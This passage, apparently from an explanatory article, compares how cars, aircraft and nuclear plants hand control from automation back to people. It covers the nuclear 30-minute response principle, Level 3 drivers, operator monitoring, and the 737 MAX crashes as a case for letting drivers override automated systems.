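| If nobody acts | The car stops, possibly in its lane | If the autopilot is off, nobody is controlling the flight path | Automatic systems shut the reactor down and cool it for a limited time |
| Practice at the rare task | Usually none | Simulator sessions, often with familiar failures | Simulator sessions and emergency exercises |

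The principle behind the 30-minute wait also applies to cars. The machine should keep things safe until the person has had time to understand the problem. The wait itself would be too long, because a car would have avoided or hit the hazard by then. A car can keep its occupants safe by slowing down or stopping, and can often reach a safe state faster than a reactor, whose fuel still needs cooling after shutdown. An aircraft can't stop in flight, but when its speed readings fail, its autopilot could in principle hold the nose angle and thrust that pilots are supposed to set from memory.

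ONR accepts that some people can respond much faster than 30 minutes, such as a crane driver who is already operating the crane, can recognise the few possible faults and can always make the load safe by stopping. A Level 3 driver who is watching a film gets a clear signal but meets few of the other conditions. This driver has not been following the traffic and may have to choose between braking, steering and carrying on. By this test, a designer could more easily justify asking a driver to confirm a stop than to steer around a crash.

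Clear messages about the cause of a problem should help in all three settings, and are easy to add where the machine already has the information. Practice is harder to bring to driving, since a carmaker cannot send every driver to a simulator as an airline sends its pilots. The benefit of a second person also depends on the setting. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* notes that crew members can monitor and support each other, and proposes an automatic monitor for pilots who fly alone. A driver monitoring system does part of a second crew member's job, but it cannot take the wheel or read out a checklist.

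The nuclear rule against switching off a working safety system is riskier to copy in cars. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, false readings from a single sensor made an automatic system repeatedly push the plane's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. A car that resists a driver's startled swerve may prevent a crash, but the driver needs to be able to override the car if it has misread the road.
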